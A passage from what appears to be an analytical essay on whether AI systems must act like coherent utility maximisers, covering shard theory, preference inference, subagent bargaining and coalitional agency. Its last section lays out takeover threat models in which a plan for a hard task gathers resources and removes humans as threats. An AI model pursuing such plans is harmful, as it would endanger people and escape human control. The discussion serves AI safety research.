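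Grace replied that a system can have goals weakly, meaning that it has some sort of drive towards something at least sometimes, or strongly, meaning that its decisions maximise expected utility. Grace and Shah then largely agreed that coherence can give a system a reason to move from weak goals to strong ones, but that another argument is needed to show that an intelligent system will have even weak goals. Shah considered the step from intelligence to weak goals the less secure one, and mentioned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a system that may not care about anything.

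Shard theory could supply that missing step. A shard that pulls decisions towards diamonds whenever one is in view is, at least sometimes, a drive towards something. Someone who accepts the theory has a reason to think that training produces weak goals, which coherence might then strengthen. The two pictures are more compatible here than P1 suggests. But this compatibility depends on what the system contains, so a defender can't use Grace's version of the argument and also insist that coherence arguments have nothing to do with internals.

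### One policy, many planners and rewards

A formal result makes it hard for a mentalist to recover a system's real goals from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a policy as the output of a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into choices. They show that every policy fits more than one pair of planner and reward function.

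The woman's choice between two months of dog care and a prize draw for a diamond is enough to see how this works. Let p be her chance of winning the draw. She buys the care when p is below 50 per cent and enters the draw when it is above. At least three pairs produce these choices:

- A rational planner: the care is worth 20 and the draw is worth 40p, and she picks the option with the higher value.
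- An anti-rational planner: the care is worth −20 and the draw is worth −40p, and she picks the option with the lower value.
- An indifferent planner: both options are worth 0, and she follows a fixed rule to buy the care if p is below 50 per cent and enter the draw if it is above.

At a 30 per cent chance, the rational planner compares 20 with 12 and buys the care. The anti-rational planner compares −20 with −12 and also buys it, because −20 is lower. At a 60 per cent chance, the comparisons are 20 with 24 and −20 with −24, so both enter the draw. The indifferent planner makes the same choice each time. Observing more choices won't help distinguish the three planners, because they agree at every probability except exactly 50 per cent, where the choice is open.

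Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't justify rejecting the anti-rational story as absurd or the indifferent one as too convenient. The anti-rational pair is only two minus signs longer than the rational one, and the indifferent pair doesn't need a reward function. Yet acting on the wrong pair could do harm. A helper who believed the anti-rational story would put the woman's £200 into the draw even at a 30 per cent chance, and she would lose 8 units of value if the rational story were true. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions that observation alone can't provide. One such assumption would be that people's choices usually serve their aims.

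Their result concerns what an observer can learn from a policy. Someone who could also look inside a network might find that it only checks whether p is above a threshold and never computes anything like 40p, which would favour the indifferent story. It would be harder to tell whether the network maximises a quantity or minimises its negative. The computations could be almost identical, so the observer would still have to decide what counts as wanting something.

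McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, allow an observer to vary the beliefs as well as the goals attributed to the system. The observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. To interpret the system as an agent, the observer specifies the environment it supposedly believes it is in, which need not be the real one, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would give a higher probability of at least one success in that environment.

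Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. Every deterministic policy also has an interpretation on which it is the only optimal policy. To construct it, the observer supposes the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. This resembles Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. McGregor and colleagues note that this is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

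Their framework also shows how hard it can be to read beliefs from behaviour. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. Nine times out of ten it succeeds at its first step and enters room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell which room it is in or whether it has succeeded. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. The agent should always choose B, because in X it has nothing left to gain. Its behaviour fits two explanations. It may believe it is in Y, although it is probably in X, or it may consider X more likely but know that only the first success counts.

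Limits on a system's internals can still be detectable in its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, a man must take the second of two exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves at the first one, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time. A driver with a memory would have no reason to toss coins, so an observer who can assume that the man is doing his best could infer from his random behaviour that he lacks a memory.

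The framework offers no way to tell which permissible interpretation is better or more natural. McGregor and colleagues list this as a crucial missing component, since Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer may lie in limits such as the driver's, but they have only begun to work this out.

### Block's lookup-table machine

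In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to argue that behaviour doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent. Its programmers start with every possible typed conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which one side comes across as an ordinary person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would do as well as a person in a one-hour test, whatever the judge typed, but it only looks up replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

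Block doesn't think every difference in processing matters. If Martians talked and traded with people, wrote for human journals and made films that people enjoyed, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were different. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its processing.

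A similar machine could make choices using a table that lists, for every situation it could meet, the option that maximises the expected value of some utility function. The machine would fit the coherence picture perfectly, even in DragonGod's strong sense, without containing any utilities or probabilities. This supports P1 on the behaviourist reading, since no amount of coherent behaviour would show that the machine calculates anything.

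However, nobody could build either machine for a large enough set of situations. If a judge's remarks have ten words each, drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand, there are 10³⁰ possible opening remarks and 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of three, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real system that responds sensibly to so many sequences must reuse the same computations in different cases. An observer who knows a system's rough size can rule out a complete table from its behaviour, without examining its internals.

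This is useful, but it does little to separate the two pictures. The anti-rational planner is about as compact as the rational one, so size limits don't exclude it. They also don't distinguish a single stored exchange rate for dogs and diamonds from a few context-dependent influences, because both take up little room. To tell these apart, an observer would need to find new situations where they lead to different choices, or look inside the system.

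### Utility functions and health points

In a comment on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of characters in a game. A character dies when its points drop to 0, and one could prove theorems about a certain class of games, such as that having more points is always good. People also die if they suffer enough damage, so they must have something like health points. But it doesn't follow that we can learn much about human health from the theorems. Ngo thinks expected utility is likewise well defined in some formal settings and clearly related to something important about real agents, but that nobody yet understands the relationship well.

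The comparison was partly a criticism of Grace's appeal to internal features, since her tentative account of preferences ended up relying on behaviour. Ngo pointed out that one could just as easily call health points internal and define them by a tendency to die in a range of circumstances. He agreed that preferences are hard to define without mentioning behaviour, and blamed this on how little cognitive science has established so far.

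Another commenter used the comparison to defend coherence arguments. Suppose someone proved that doctors could best decide whom to treat first by giving each patient health points, where similar injuries take away similar numbers of points from different people and anyone who reaches 0 will very probably die. That would be a great advance in medicine, even if the proof relied on an undefined notion of damage. Coherence arguments could likewise be valuable without a definition of caring about something.

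Ngo accepted that such a system would be good if it helped doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. He objected to using it for design, because a team trying to build an artificial liver "with the most HP possible" would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways. He thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake by neglecting the concepts, instincts and desires that make up goals. A third participant hoped to repair the formalism by restricting it to utility functions that make sense given how an agent thinks. Ngo doubted this would work, recalling that early AI researchers had tried to translate internal concepts into mathematics and failed badly, though he called this a nudge and not a decisive objection.

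Both sides of this exchange can be right, because they have different tasks in mind. The accountant's task is like that of the doctor with a queue of patients. He needs to predict what the woman will buy in familiar conditions, and her utility function lets him do that. A developer who wants a system to keep caring about people when its surroundings change has a task more like that of the team building the liver. She needs to know which parts of the system produce that concern and what activates them, and two systems with the same record of choices may differ on both.

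## When a mind with many parts behaves as if it had one goal

A developer who found one part of a network that favoured dogs and another that favoured diamonds would still need to know how the network combines the two into a single choice. Some rules for combining parts produce an expected utility maximiser's behaviour, while others produce an agent that will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. To compare the rules, suppose each part has its own utility function. Most shards don't have anything so well defined, but without this assumption there would be no utilities to add up.

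An example agent with two parts is enough for most purposes. Part 1 values a diamond at 10 and a dog at 0, and part 2 values a dog at 10 and a diamond at 0. Each pound the agent spends counts as a loss of 1 for both parts.

### Fixed weights and Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest rule gives each part a fixed weight and adds up the results:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a diamond is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the whole agent and a dog is worth 2, so the agent will pay up to £6 to swap a dog for a diamond. U is an ordinary utility function, so an agent that follows this rule is an expected utility maximiser, however many parts it has.

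The economist John Harsanyi proved a result in the other direction, about when a group's preferences must take this form. He had societies in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to the parts of one agent. His theorem assumes that:

- each member's preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- the group's preferences between the same lotteries also meet them;
- the members and the group agree on the probabilities;
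- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some members prefer X to Y and none prefers Y to X, the group prefers X.

The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with fixed positive weights, plus a constant that does not affect any choice.

The second assumption is a strong one here, because it already treats the group as a maximiser. Harsanyi's theorem narrows down which utility function a unified mind would have, but it gives no reason to expect a mind with many parts to be unified.

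In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove a version without that assumption. They consider a machine that acts for two people, and assume only that its policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. They also let the machine choose between policies at random before it starts.

The random choice matters because a mixture of policies can beat another policy for both people even when no single policy does. Suppose three policies give the two people expected utilities of (100, 0), (70, 70) and (0, 100), and a fourth gives them (20, 85). None of the first three beats the fourth for both people. But a machine that follows the second policy with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.7 gives them (21, 91), which is better for both. No pair of weights makes the fourth policy the best. If the weights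 sum to 1, its weighted total is higher than that of (70, 70) only when the first person's weight is below about 0.23, and higher than that of (0, 100) only when that weight is above about 0.43.

This holds generally. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one person's expected utility on each axis. Choosing randomly between policies fills in any dents in the shape the points form, so a straight line can touch the shape anywhere on its outer edge without cutting through it. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on that edge. The slope of the line touching it gives a pair of weights, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. When the two people have the same beliefs, the weights stay the same throughout, and the machine acts as a single maximiser would.

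This supports the compatibility claim better than the money pumps do, because it starts with conflicting goals and derives a single utility function from the premise that the agent wastes nothing. It also makes Udell's remark about "the limit of perfect negotiation" precise. But it doesn't determine the weights. As Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a policy that serves one person and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. Knowing only that a network has reached an efficient bargain, we can infer that it has some exchange rate between dogs and diamonds, but not what the rate is. Udell's hope that a few human-value shards would win a useful share of the bargain depends on the weights.

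### Weights that change with the context

Shard theory gives little reason to expect fixed weights, since a shard's influence depends on what has activated it. Suppose part 1 has a weight of 0.8 and part 2 a weight of 0.2 in context X (say, the jeweller's), and the weights are reversed in context Y (say, the kennels). A diamond is then worth 8 in X and 2 in Y, and a dog is worth 2 in X and 8 in Y.

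The agent arrives in X with a dog, and a dealer offers to swap the dog for a diamond for a £1 fee. The agent values the diamond less the fee at 7 and the dog at 2, so it accepts. In Y, someone offers to swap the diamond for a dog for another £1. By the agent's new weights, this swap also raises the value of what it has from 2 to 7, so it accepts. It now has a dog again, but £2 less. If only what it ends up with matters, both of its parts are worse off by 2 than if it had refused both offers, and ten rounds would cost it £20.

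Foresight helps here, as it did for the candidate with the job offers. In X, the agent can work out that it will swap back in Y, so accepting the diamond would leave it with a dog and £2 less. By its weights in X, that outcome is worth 0 and refusing is worth 2. It refuses and loses nothing, but it also goes without the diamond it wants in X.

One way to make this agent coherent is to keep its weights the same in both places. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it swaps once and keeps the diamond. With equal weights, a dog and a diamond are worth 5 each, so it won't pay for either swap.

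The other way is to leave the agent's valuations as they are and count the context as part of the outcome. A diamond in X and a diamond in Y are different goods, worth 8 and 2, and each visit counts separately. Swapping back and forth gives the agent 8 + 8 − 2 = 14 per round, while keeping one thing throughout gives it 8 + 2 = 10. The agent pays the £2 to get something it wants, like Grace's traveller who flies to Paris and back.

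The swaps alone may not show whether an agent is coherent in this second way or not coherent at all. Suppose an agent looks ahead but judges both visits by its current weights. If each visit counts, then in X it values swapping twice at 8 + 2 − 2 = 8 and keeping the dog at 2 + 2 = 4, so it swaps too. An offer to bind itself distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the agent is in X with a diamond and one visit to Y left, and the dealer offers to lock the diamond in a safe until that visit is over.

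| Agent | The visit to Y with the lock | The visit to Y without it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everything by its present weights | Diamond, worth 8 | Dog less £1, worth 1 | Pays up to £7 for the lock |
| Has fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Diamond, worth 8 | Diamond, worth 8 | Pays nothing for the lock |
| Counts the context as part of the outcome | Diamond in Y, worth 2 | Dog in Y less £1, worth 7 | Refuses the lock unless someone pays it at least £5 |

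People sometimes act like the first agent, for example when a man leaves his bank card at home before going to the pub because he disagrees now with what he will want later. Someone who packs a coat at noon for a cold evening is more like the third agent, because he expects his wants to change and is content to provide for the later ones. One project that Ngo has supervised treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests, which describes the man with the bank card quite well.

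### Whether one function can cover every context

In a later post, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, DragonGod argues that no such repair will work for shards. A shard's weight depends on the context, so even shards that cooperate have no fixed weights. DragonGod infers that one fixed utility function over states can't sum up a learning agent's behaviour well, "Not even in any sort of limit of reflection or enhancement".

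Whether the dog and diamond example supports this depends on what a state includes. If it includes only what the agent owns, DragonGod is right, because no function fits both swaps. The swap in X requires u(diamond) − 1 > u(dog), the swap in Y requires u(dog) − 1 > u(diamond), and adding the two gives −2 > 0. But a state of the world would normally include whether the agent is at the jeweller's or the kennels. In that case the four fixed numbers 8, 2, 2 and 8 fit every swap, so weights that vary with context aren't enough to establish the claim.

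Adding the context is different from defining utility over whole histories, which the same post's discussion dismisses as useless, though DragonGod might reply that both are cheats. A function over histories can fit any behaviour, but the four numbers imply that the agent will turn down the safe, so they are wrong if it pays for the safe instead. An agent that pays for the safe prefers, while in X, having the diamond in Y to having a dog in Y and £1 less. Once in Y, it prefers the dog. Because its preference between the same two outcomes reverses, no fixed function over states can fit it, even one that takes account of where the agent is. DragonGod's claim is true of such an agent, but shard theory doesn't settle how many trained systems would be like it.

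A further difficulty is that "active in some contexts" is ambiguous, since the context might change how much influence a part has or what the part values. In the example it changes only influence, since part 1 values a diamond at 10 everywhere. Over twenty rounds of swapping, with each visit counted, each part gets 20 × 10 − 40 = 160. If the agent instead kept the dog for ten rounds, swapped once and kept the diamond for the other ten, each part would get 10 × 20 − 1 = 199. The swapping is therefore wasteful by the parts' own standards, and perfect negotiation would end it, even though a utility function for the whole agent fits it perfectly.

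Now suppose that part 1 values a diamond only in X and part 2 values a dog only in Y. Swapping still gives each of them 160, but ten rounds each would give them only 99, because the agent would spend half its visits with something that neither part valued there. The parts would therefore keep swapping even if they negotiated perfectly. So even agents that take every available gain may act differently at the kennels, depending on which kind of context-dependence training has produced. To find out which kind an agent has, a developer would have to look inside the network or offer it something like the safe.

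One commenter on DragonGod's post thinks this gives too much importance to the parts. Even if all the values that someone has labelled in a system are contextual, the system may be flexible enough to implement coherent values that don't match any of those labels. The commenter suspects, and admits that this is an intuition, that people are more coherent than other animals mainly because they have a conscious "outer loop" with power over their shards, not because their shards are better. The woman's spreadsheet would be an example of this outer loop.

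A survey cited in the same discussion seems to support the opposite conclusion. Experts rated various entities for intelligence and coherence, and tended to rate the more intelligent ones as less coherent. They rated a single ant far more coherent than a human. The commenter replies that the experts may have been rating simplicity rather than coherence. This worry is reasonable, because anyone who assumed that the agent in the example wanted only diamonds would call its behaviour at the kennels incoherent, even though it might be getting exactly what it wanted.

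### Parts that make different predictions

So far the two parts have agreed about the facts. But shards needn't share all of their world model, so they might also expect different things to happen. If they do, efficiency no longer leads to fixed weights.

Critch and Russell give an example in which two people disagree in advance about a cake's colour, and the same numbers work if they disagree about the weather. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them tomorrow. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will rain, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it won't. If the robot halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it rains and Bob the whole cake when it's dry, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Today they both prefer the bet, even though neither cares about the weather for its own sake.

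No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore gives the cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, halves it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3. None of these scores depends on the weather, so the weather could affect the robot's choice only by breaking a tie when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3. Critch and Russell show that even then, one of the two people would expect less than 27.

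The efficient rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability that he or she gave to what then happened:

new weight of person i ∝ old weight of person i × Pᵢ(what the robot observed, given what it did).

If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and giving them half each scores 20, so Alice gets the cake. The rule has less effect when they disagree only mildly. If each had been only 60 per cent sure of their forecast, the weights after rain would be 0.6 and 0.4. A whole cake for Alice would then score 18, less than the 20 for half each, so the robot would halve it. The robot also uses Alice's beliefs to judge what an action will do for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge what it will do for Bob.

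Critch shows that the robot's policy is also optimal for a single agent that is unsure which of two outlooks is correct, so an observer who saw only the robot's changing priorities might be wrong to conclude that it had no stable goal. Either the world works as Alice thinks and the agent should serve her utility function, or it works as Bob thinks and the agent should serve his. The weights are the agent's probabilities for the two cases. The proof introduces the hidden fact of which case holds for convenience, and nothing in the world corresponds to it. However, Critch suggests that a person approximately following such a policy might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

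This means perfect negotiation between shards would lead to one fixed blend of their utilities only if the shards agreed about the facts. Otherwise the blend would keep shifting towards the shards that had predicted better. Under Critch's rule, a weight changes only when something happens that the parts expected to different degrees, and anyone who knows their predictions can calculate by how much. When the agent walks from the jeweller's to the kennels, both parts know where it is going, so their weights don't change. In shard theory, by contrast, a shard's activation depends on past reward, and a shard could have been rewarded often in some situation and still predict badly there.

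The result also needs conditions that shards may not meet. It assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Critch warns that they might misreport their beliefs or utilities to get a better deal, and that either of them might do better by walking away. Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if both sides remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. On a rainy day Bob has no cake and a tenth of the influence, so he would do better to break the agreement. A robot can be built to ignore him, but a shard that loses its bet is still part of the network that has to carry out the agreement.

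### Parts with vetoes

A more cautious rule lets the agent accept a swap only if the swap leaves no part worse off. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth proposed committees of parts as a model for systems that no single utility function fits. DragonGod, who describes the proposal as Pareto-optimality over a set of utility functions, excluded it from the attack on strong coherence and thought it came "very close to being an ideal model of agency".

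If each part has a veto, an agent that has a dog won't swap it for a diamond, because part 2 would lose 10, and an agent that has a diamond won't swap it for a dog. Adding a pound to either side doesn't change its answer, so this is a preferential gap and the agent's preferences are incomplete. The agent is also safe from the dealer in X and the dealer in Y. It never accepts a swap that lowers either part's utility, so it can't end a series of swaps with what it had at first and less money.

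This safety makes the agent miss some bargains. Suppose it has one dog and one diamond, and one of its parts values only dogs while the other values only diamonds, at 10 each. Someone will toss a coin and then offer the agent either three diamonds for its dog or three dogs for its diamond. One part will veto whichever offer comes. If the agent accepted, it would have four of one thing and none of the other, so before the toss each part could expect ½ × 40 = 20. Both parts would therefore expect to gain by agreeing before the toss to give up the veto.

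Gains like this are the reason to doubt that a capable agent would remain a committee. Wentworth came to share that doubt in *Why Not Subagents*, written with Lorell. The agent that signs the contract acts like a maximiser with equal weights, since accepting either offer raises the sum of its parts' utilities from 20 to 40. But a committee can get this gain without becoming a maximiser in general. If each part can veto only whole plans, and does so before the coin lands, neither will object to a plan to accept whichever offer comes. The agent still has no preference in a simple choice between a dog and a diamond, because no plan for that choice is better for both parts. This fits Petersen's result that an agent needn't fill its preferential gaps to avoid sure losses.

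DragonGod complained instead, in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, that even a committee is more coherent than people are. People's preferences change over time and are active to different degrees in different contexts, whereas Wentworth's committee is fixed. Another forum user asked for examples and didn't get any, but the dog and the diamond provide one. Suppose that only part 1 is active in X, only part 2 is active in Y, and an inactive part has no veto. Then nothing blocks the swap to a diamond in X or the swap back in Y, and the agent ends up £2 poorer. Vetoes protect an agent only if every part has one in every context, and shards by definition don't. An agent made of shards would therefore need something else that was active in every context, such as the habit of checking a spreadsheet, to have even the limited coherence of a committee.

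DragonGod thought Wentworth's model could be extended to cover people, and that seems right. A committee whose membership depended on the context would probably describe the woman with the dogs and the diamonds fairly well. But it would lose the protection against money pumps that made committees an attractive model of capable agents.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

All the rules so far are written from the point of view of an outsider who can set the weights or enforce the contract. In 2025 Richard Ngo proposed an account of intelligent agency, which he calls coalitional agency, that starts from parts with no such outsider to rely on. On this account, an agent consists of subagents that partly cooperate and partly compete, and each subagent may consist of smaller ones.

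Ngo argues that the members of a coalition would often be foolish to accept fixed weights. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximises the weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, so the tiniest incentive could lead the agent to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin. But an expected utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever lost the toss would want to break the agreement.

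In response to the cake example, one reader pointed out that if Alice values cake in proportion to its size, she is happy with an even chance of getting twice as much. Another observed that people with more ordinary preferences would reach an efficient compromise without a coin. The same happens in the weather example, where a second half-cake is worth less than the first and a robot with fixed weights halves the cake for any r between 1/3 and 2/3.

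Ngo accepted these points but said his real concern was bargaining under less ideal conditions. A part can lie about its utilities, and nobody can work out in advance what a coalition should do in every situation. He therefore expects the parts to bargain over procedures they can trust. The best-known example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Others are voting, picking a part at random for each decision, and putting one part in charge of each type of decision.

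The last of these looks much like a mind made of shards, with part 1 in charge at the jeweller's and part 2 in charge at the kennels. Ngo compares it to a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions, and their decisions sometimes clash because they haven't had time to talk. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving full weight to the other's wishes. But the other would have to trust the first to keep doing so, and might sensibly prefer to keep some power and put up with the clashes.

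In the dog and diamond example, swapping back and forth for twenty rounds gives each part 160, while the better plan of ten rounds each gives them 199. Under the better plan the agent keeps the dog first, so part 1 has to trust part 2 to give the dog up later, and gets nothing if it doesn't. The plan is worth more to part 1 than swapping only if the chance that part 2 keeps to it is above 160/199, or about 80 per cent. Below that, part 1 does better by swapping, so the agent loses £2 a round even though neither part has made a mistake.

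This complicates P2, the appeal to the capability limit. If the agent's parts cannot bind one another, the better plan isn't one of its options, and it can be at the capability limit while still giving up resources only to end up where it started. A defender could reply that a very capable agent would find a way to bind its parts. Training might also bind them, since it changes the parts directly, without needing their consent. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on how the agent is built and trained, which P1 was supposed to make irrelevant.

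One participant proposed a solution for two separate AI systems: they could jointly supervise the building of a successor, check that it has the agreed program, and then hand over their resources to it. Ngo replied that this works only if the program contains an explicit utility function, because if it is a neural network that nobody can interpret, neither system knows what it is agreeing to. The shards in a trained network have the same problem, because their utilities aren't written down anywhere.

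Ngo suggests combining several mechanisms. The parts would form expectations through something like a prediction market, choose plans by auction, and decide what to value by voting. For the voting he favours a random ballot, in which each part's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that part's share of the votes. An observer could see the difference between this agent and a maximiser. With vote shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent would take the diamond four times out of five, while a maximiser with the same weights would take it every time. The difference shrinks when the parts can compromise. Suppose they had equal shares and there was a third option that each valued at 7. Both would vote for it, since the ballot between dog and diamond is worth only 5 to each, and a maximiser with equal weights would choose it too. Ngo presents the scheme as a hypothesis, and he has no theorem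 yet about which procedures the parts of a mind would settle on.

A critic who heard Ngo present these ideas doubts that coalitions last in highly optimised systems. A basic chess engine, which searches ahead and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote, is a useful agent without any subagents. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but they are so specialised that from a distance the colony looks and acts like a single jellyfish. The critic expects further optimisation to turn most subagents into mere components in the same way, and notes that the best machine learning systems aren't built as coalitions. That last point is weaker than it looks, because shard theory predicts that separate influences will form during training even in networks that nobody built as coalitions.

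In reply, Ngo granted that coalitions and idealised single-goal agents become alike in the limit of optimality. But he puts that limit very far away. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can make moves that break every rule of thumb because it has calculated so many continuations. An agent would have to plan that precisely in the real world before the single-goal model described it well, and Ngo thinks this is far beyond what he would already call superintelligence. Until then, he expects agents to do better if one part can object to another's clever plan on the grounds that plans like it usually fail, even when it can't say where this one goes wrong. (Another post, *Coalitional agency*, adds that AI systems may protect the goals they have instead of merging them into one.)

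Ngo's position is close to P2, since he agrees that the single-goal picture is right about the ideal case. He rejects P4 for every system anyone is likely to encounter, because a coalition that falls short of the ideal will sometimes drop a plan that a maximiser with the same information would carry out.

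## Whether hard tasks themselves force goal-directed behaviour

A coalition of shards that sometimes drops a plan a maximiser would carry out should also fail at any task that requires such a plan. Some writers infer that an AI's internals don't matter for the hardest tasks. They argue that curing cancer takes a certain kind of plan, that such plans are dangerous whatever produces them, and that a system made of shards could therefore do it only by acting much like a maximiser.

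### Danger in the space of plans

In a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky described hard problems as problems of search. A solver has many possible actions, a way to work out what each would lead to, and a way to score the results. Because the world is complicated, even a simple result can require complicated actions. A hunter-gatherer who moves to another valley has to do different things to get food, but she still finds it. Her mind, whatever else it does, must therefore pick out actions that lead to food. A rule book of the form "if you observe this, do that" would need an unmanageable number of entries to do as well.

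Yudkowsky also argued that abilities come in bundles. A system that learns to drive red cars well will be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thinks that doing science and taking over the world have much more in common than people realise, so people overestimate how far an AI could get in science without also gaining the abilities needed to take over.

Raymond Arnold's partly fictionalised dialogue with John Wentworth, *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, presents an argument that doesn't depend on the AI being an agent. It starts with a hypothetical list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources. Most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values, because specifying those values takes far more information than specifying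 how to pursue a goal effectively. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, takes no action in the world, but if someone asks it for a plan, its answer comes from the same list. Wentworth argues that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, rather than in the AI that makes the decisions, where people tend to look for it.

Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) puts the idea most boldly, locating the danger "in the task itself". His example of a hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a working brain on a computer. If someone drew a plan at random from all the writable plans that would succeed, with the odds weighted by length, Bensinger expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Success would take knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The plan would also be more likely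 to succeed if it gathered as many resources as possible and eliminated threats. People's bodies, food and air are resources, and people are a threat because they might build a rival AI.

Put together, these versions give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

- (T1) Achieving some goals takes knowledge, technology and resources that could also do great harm.
- (T2) Most plans that would achieve such a goal gather resources and remove threats, because those steps help with almost any goal.
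- (T3) Most ways of doing this harm people, because avoiding harm depends on many details that a plan can ignore and still succeed.
- (T4) An AI that achieves the goal will do so by something like a typical successful plan.
- (T5) So it will behave dangerously, whatever computations produced the plan.

If the argument works, much of the dispute about internals disappears. Suppose one network decides by a single utility function, another decides by many context-dependent influences, and both can invent whole-brain emulation. T5 implies that both will gather resources and disable anyone who might interfere. A safety researcher could predict this without knowing which network was which. P4, the claim that nothing observable separates the two pictures, would then be true of the behaviour people worry about most, though it might still be false of other behaviour, since the networks could use their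 resources quite differently after finishing the emulation.

### Plans, searches and final goals

People in this debate often describe AI systems or their plans as "consequentialist", and they use the word for at least three different things.

- A plan is consequentialist if its steps are there because of what they bring about. In a summary of the debate, Shah (2022) applies the word to the "world-rewriting plans" that Yudkowsky expects from advanced AI.
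- A search is consequentialist if it considers possible actions, predicts their results and chooses by those results.
- An agent's final goals are consequentialist if it cares only about how things turn out, and not also about keeping its promises along the way.

A system can be consequentialist in one of these ways without being so in the others. A cook can follow a recipe in which every step serves the finished dish, even though someone else did the search that produced it. A defence lawyer may search hard for a way to win within the rules of the court and still prefer losing to breaking them. So a system may succeed at a task that needs consequentialist plans without having consequentialist final goals. Only final goals bear directly on strong coherence, the maximisation of one fixed utility function over states.

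This difference came up between Yudkowsky and Ngo when Ngo suggested that obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied with the comparison between a rule book and a hunter-gatherer, which is a good argument for search. Ngo accepted it, but he had been asking about high-level goals, and an AI could use search to work out how best to obey. Yudkowsky still expected obedience to be much harder to train than making paperclips.

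It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to care only about outcomes. One critic said he does, but other forum users objected that his utility functions can cover whole histories of the world, not just its final state. The critic wasn't persuaded, but he removed the attribution because he cared more about what was true than about what Yudkowsky believed.

A powerful search also doesn't need a fixed target, since people search well even though their goals change. One commenter on Arnold's dialogue says that for five minutes he can act much like a machine that cleans kitchens no matter what. But if he sets out to get a new job, he may want something different by the time he finds one. He also doesn't think someone who becomes a vegan at 31 has been maximising a function that rewards eating animals until that age and penalises it afterwards. Success at a long task is therefore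 weak evidence for a utility function that never changes.

Another commenter distinguished "outcome pumps", which an outside observer would see reliably bring about some outcome, from systems that predict and evaluate outcomes themselves. He asked whether every outcome pump must also be such a system, and mentioned fires as a possible exception. Yudkowsky advised him to understand the work before the engine that does it. Yudkowsky also thinks, however, that people achieve things only to the extent that their inner parts have a structure resembling consequentialism.

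### Why a long plan has to contain a planner

Nate Soares argues in the discussion of Arnold's dialogue that, for hard tasks, an oracle does not separate a plan from the mind that made it, though it seems to. Suppose a research project involves 40 experiments, each with two possible results, and each result affects what to do next. A plan written in advance would need about a trillion branches (2⁴⁰), and its author would have to work out what to conclude from every combination of results. A researcher running the experiments has to interpret only the 40 results that occur.

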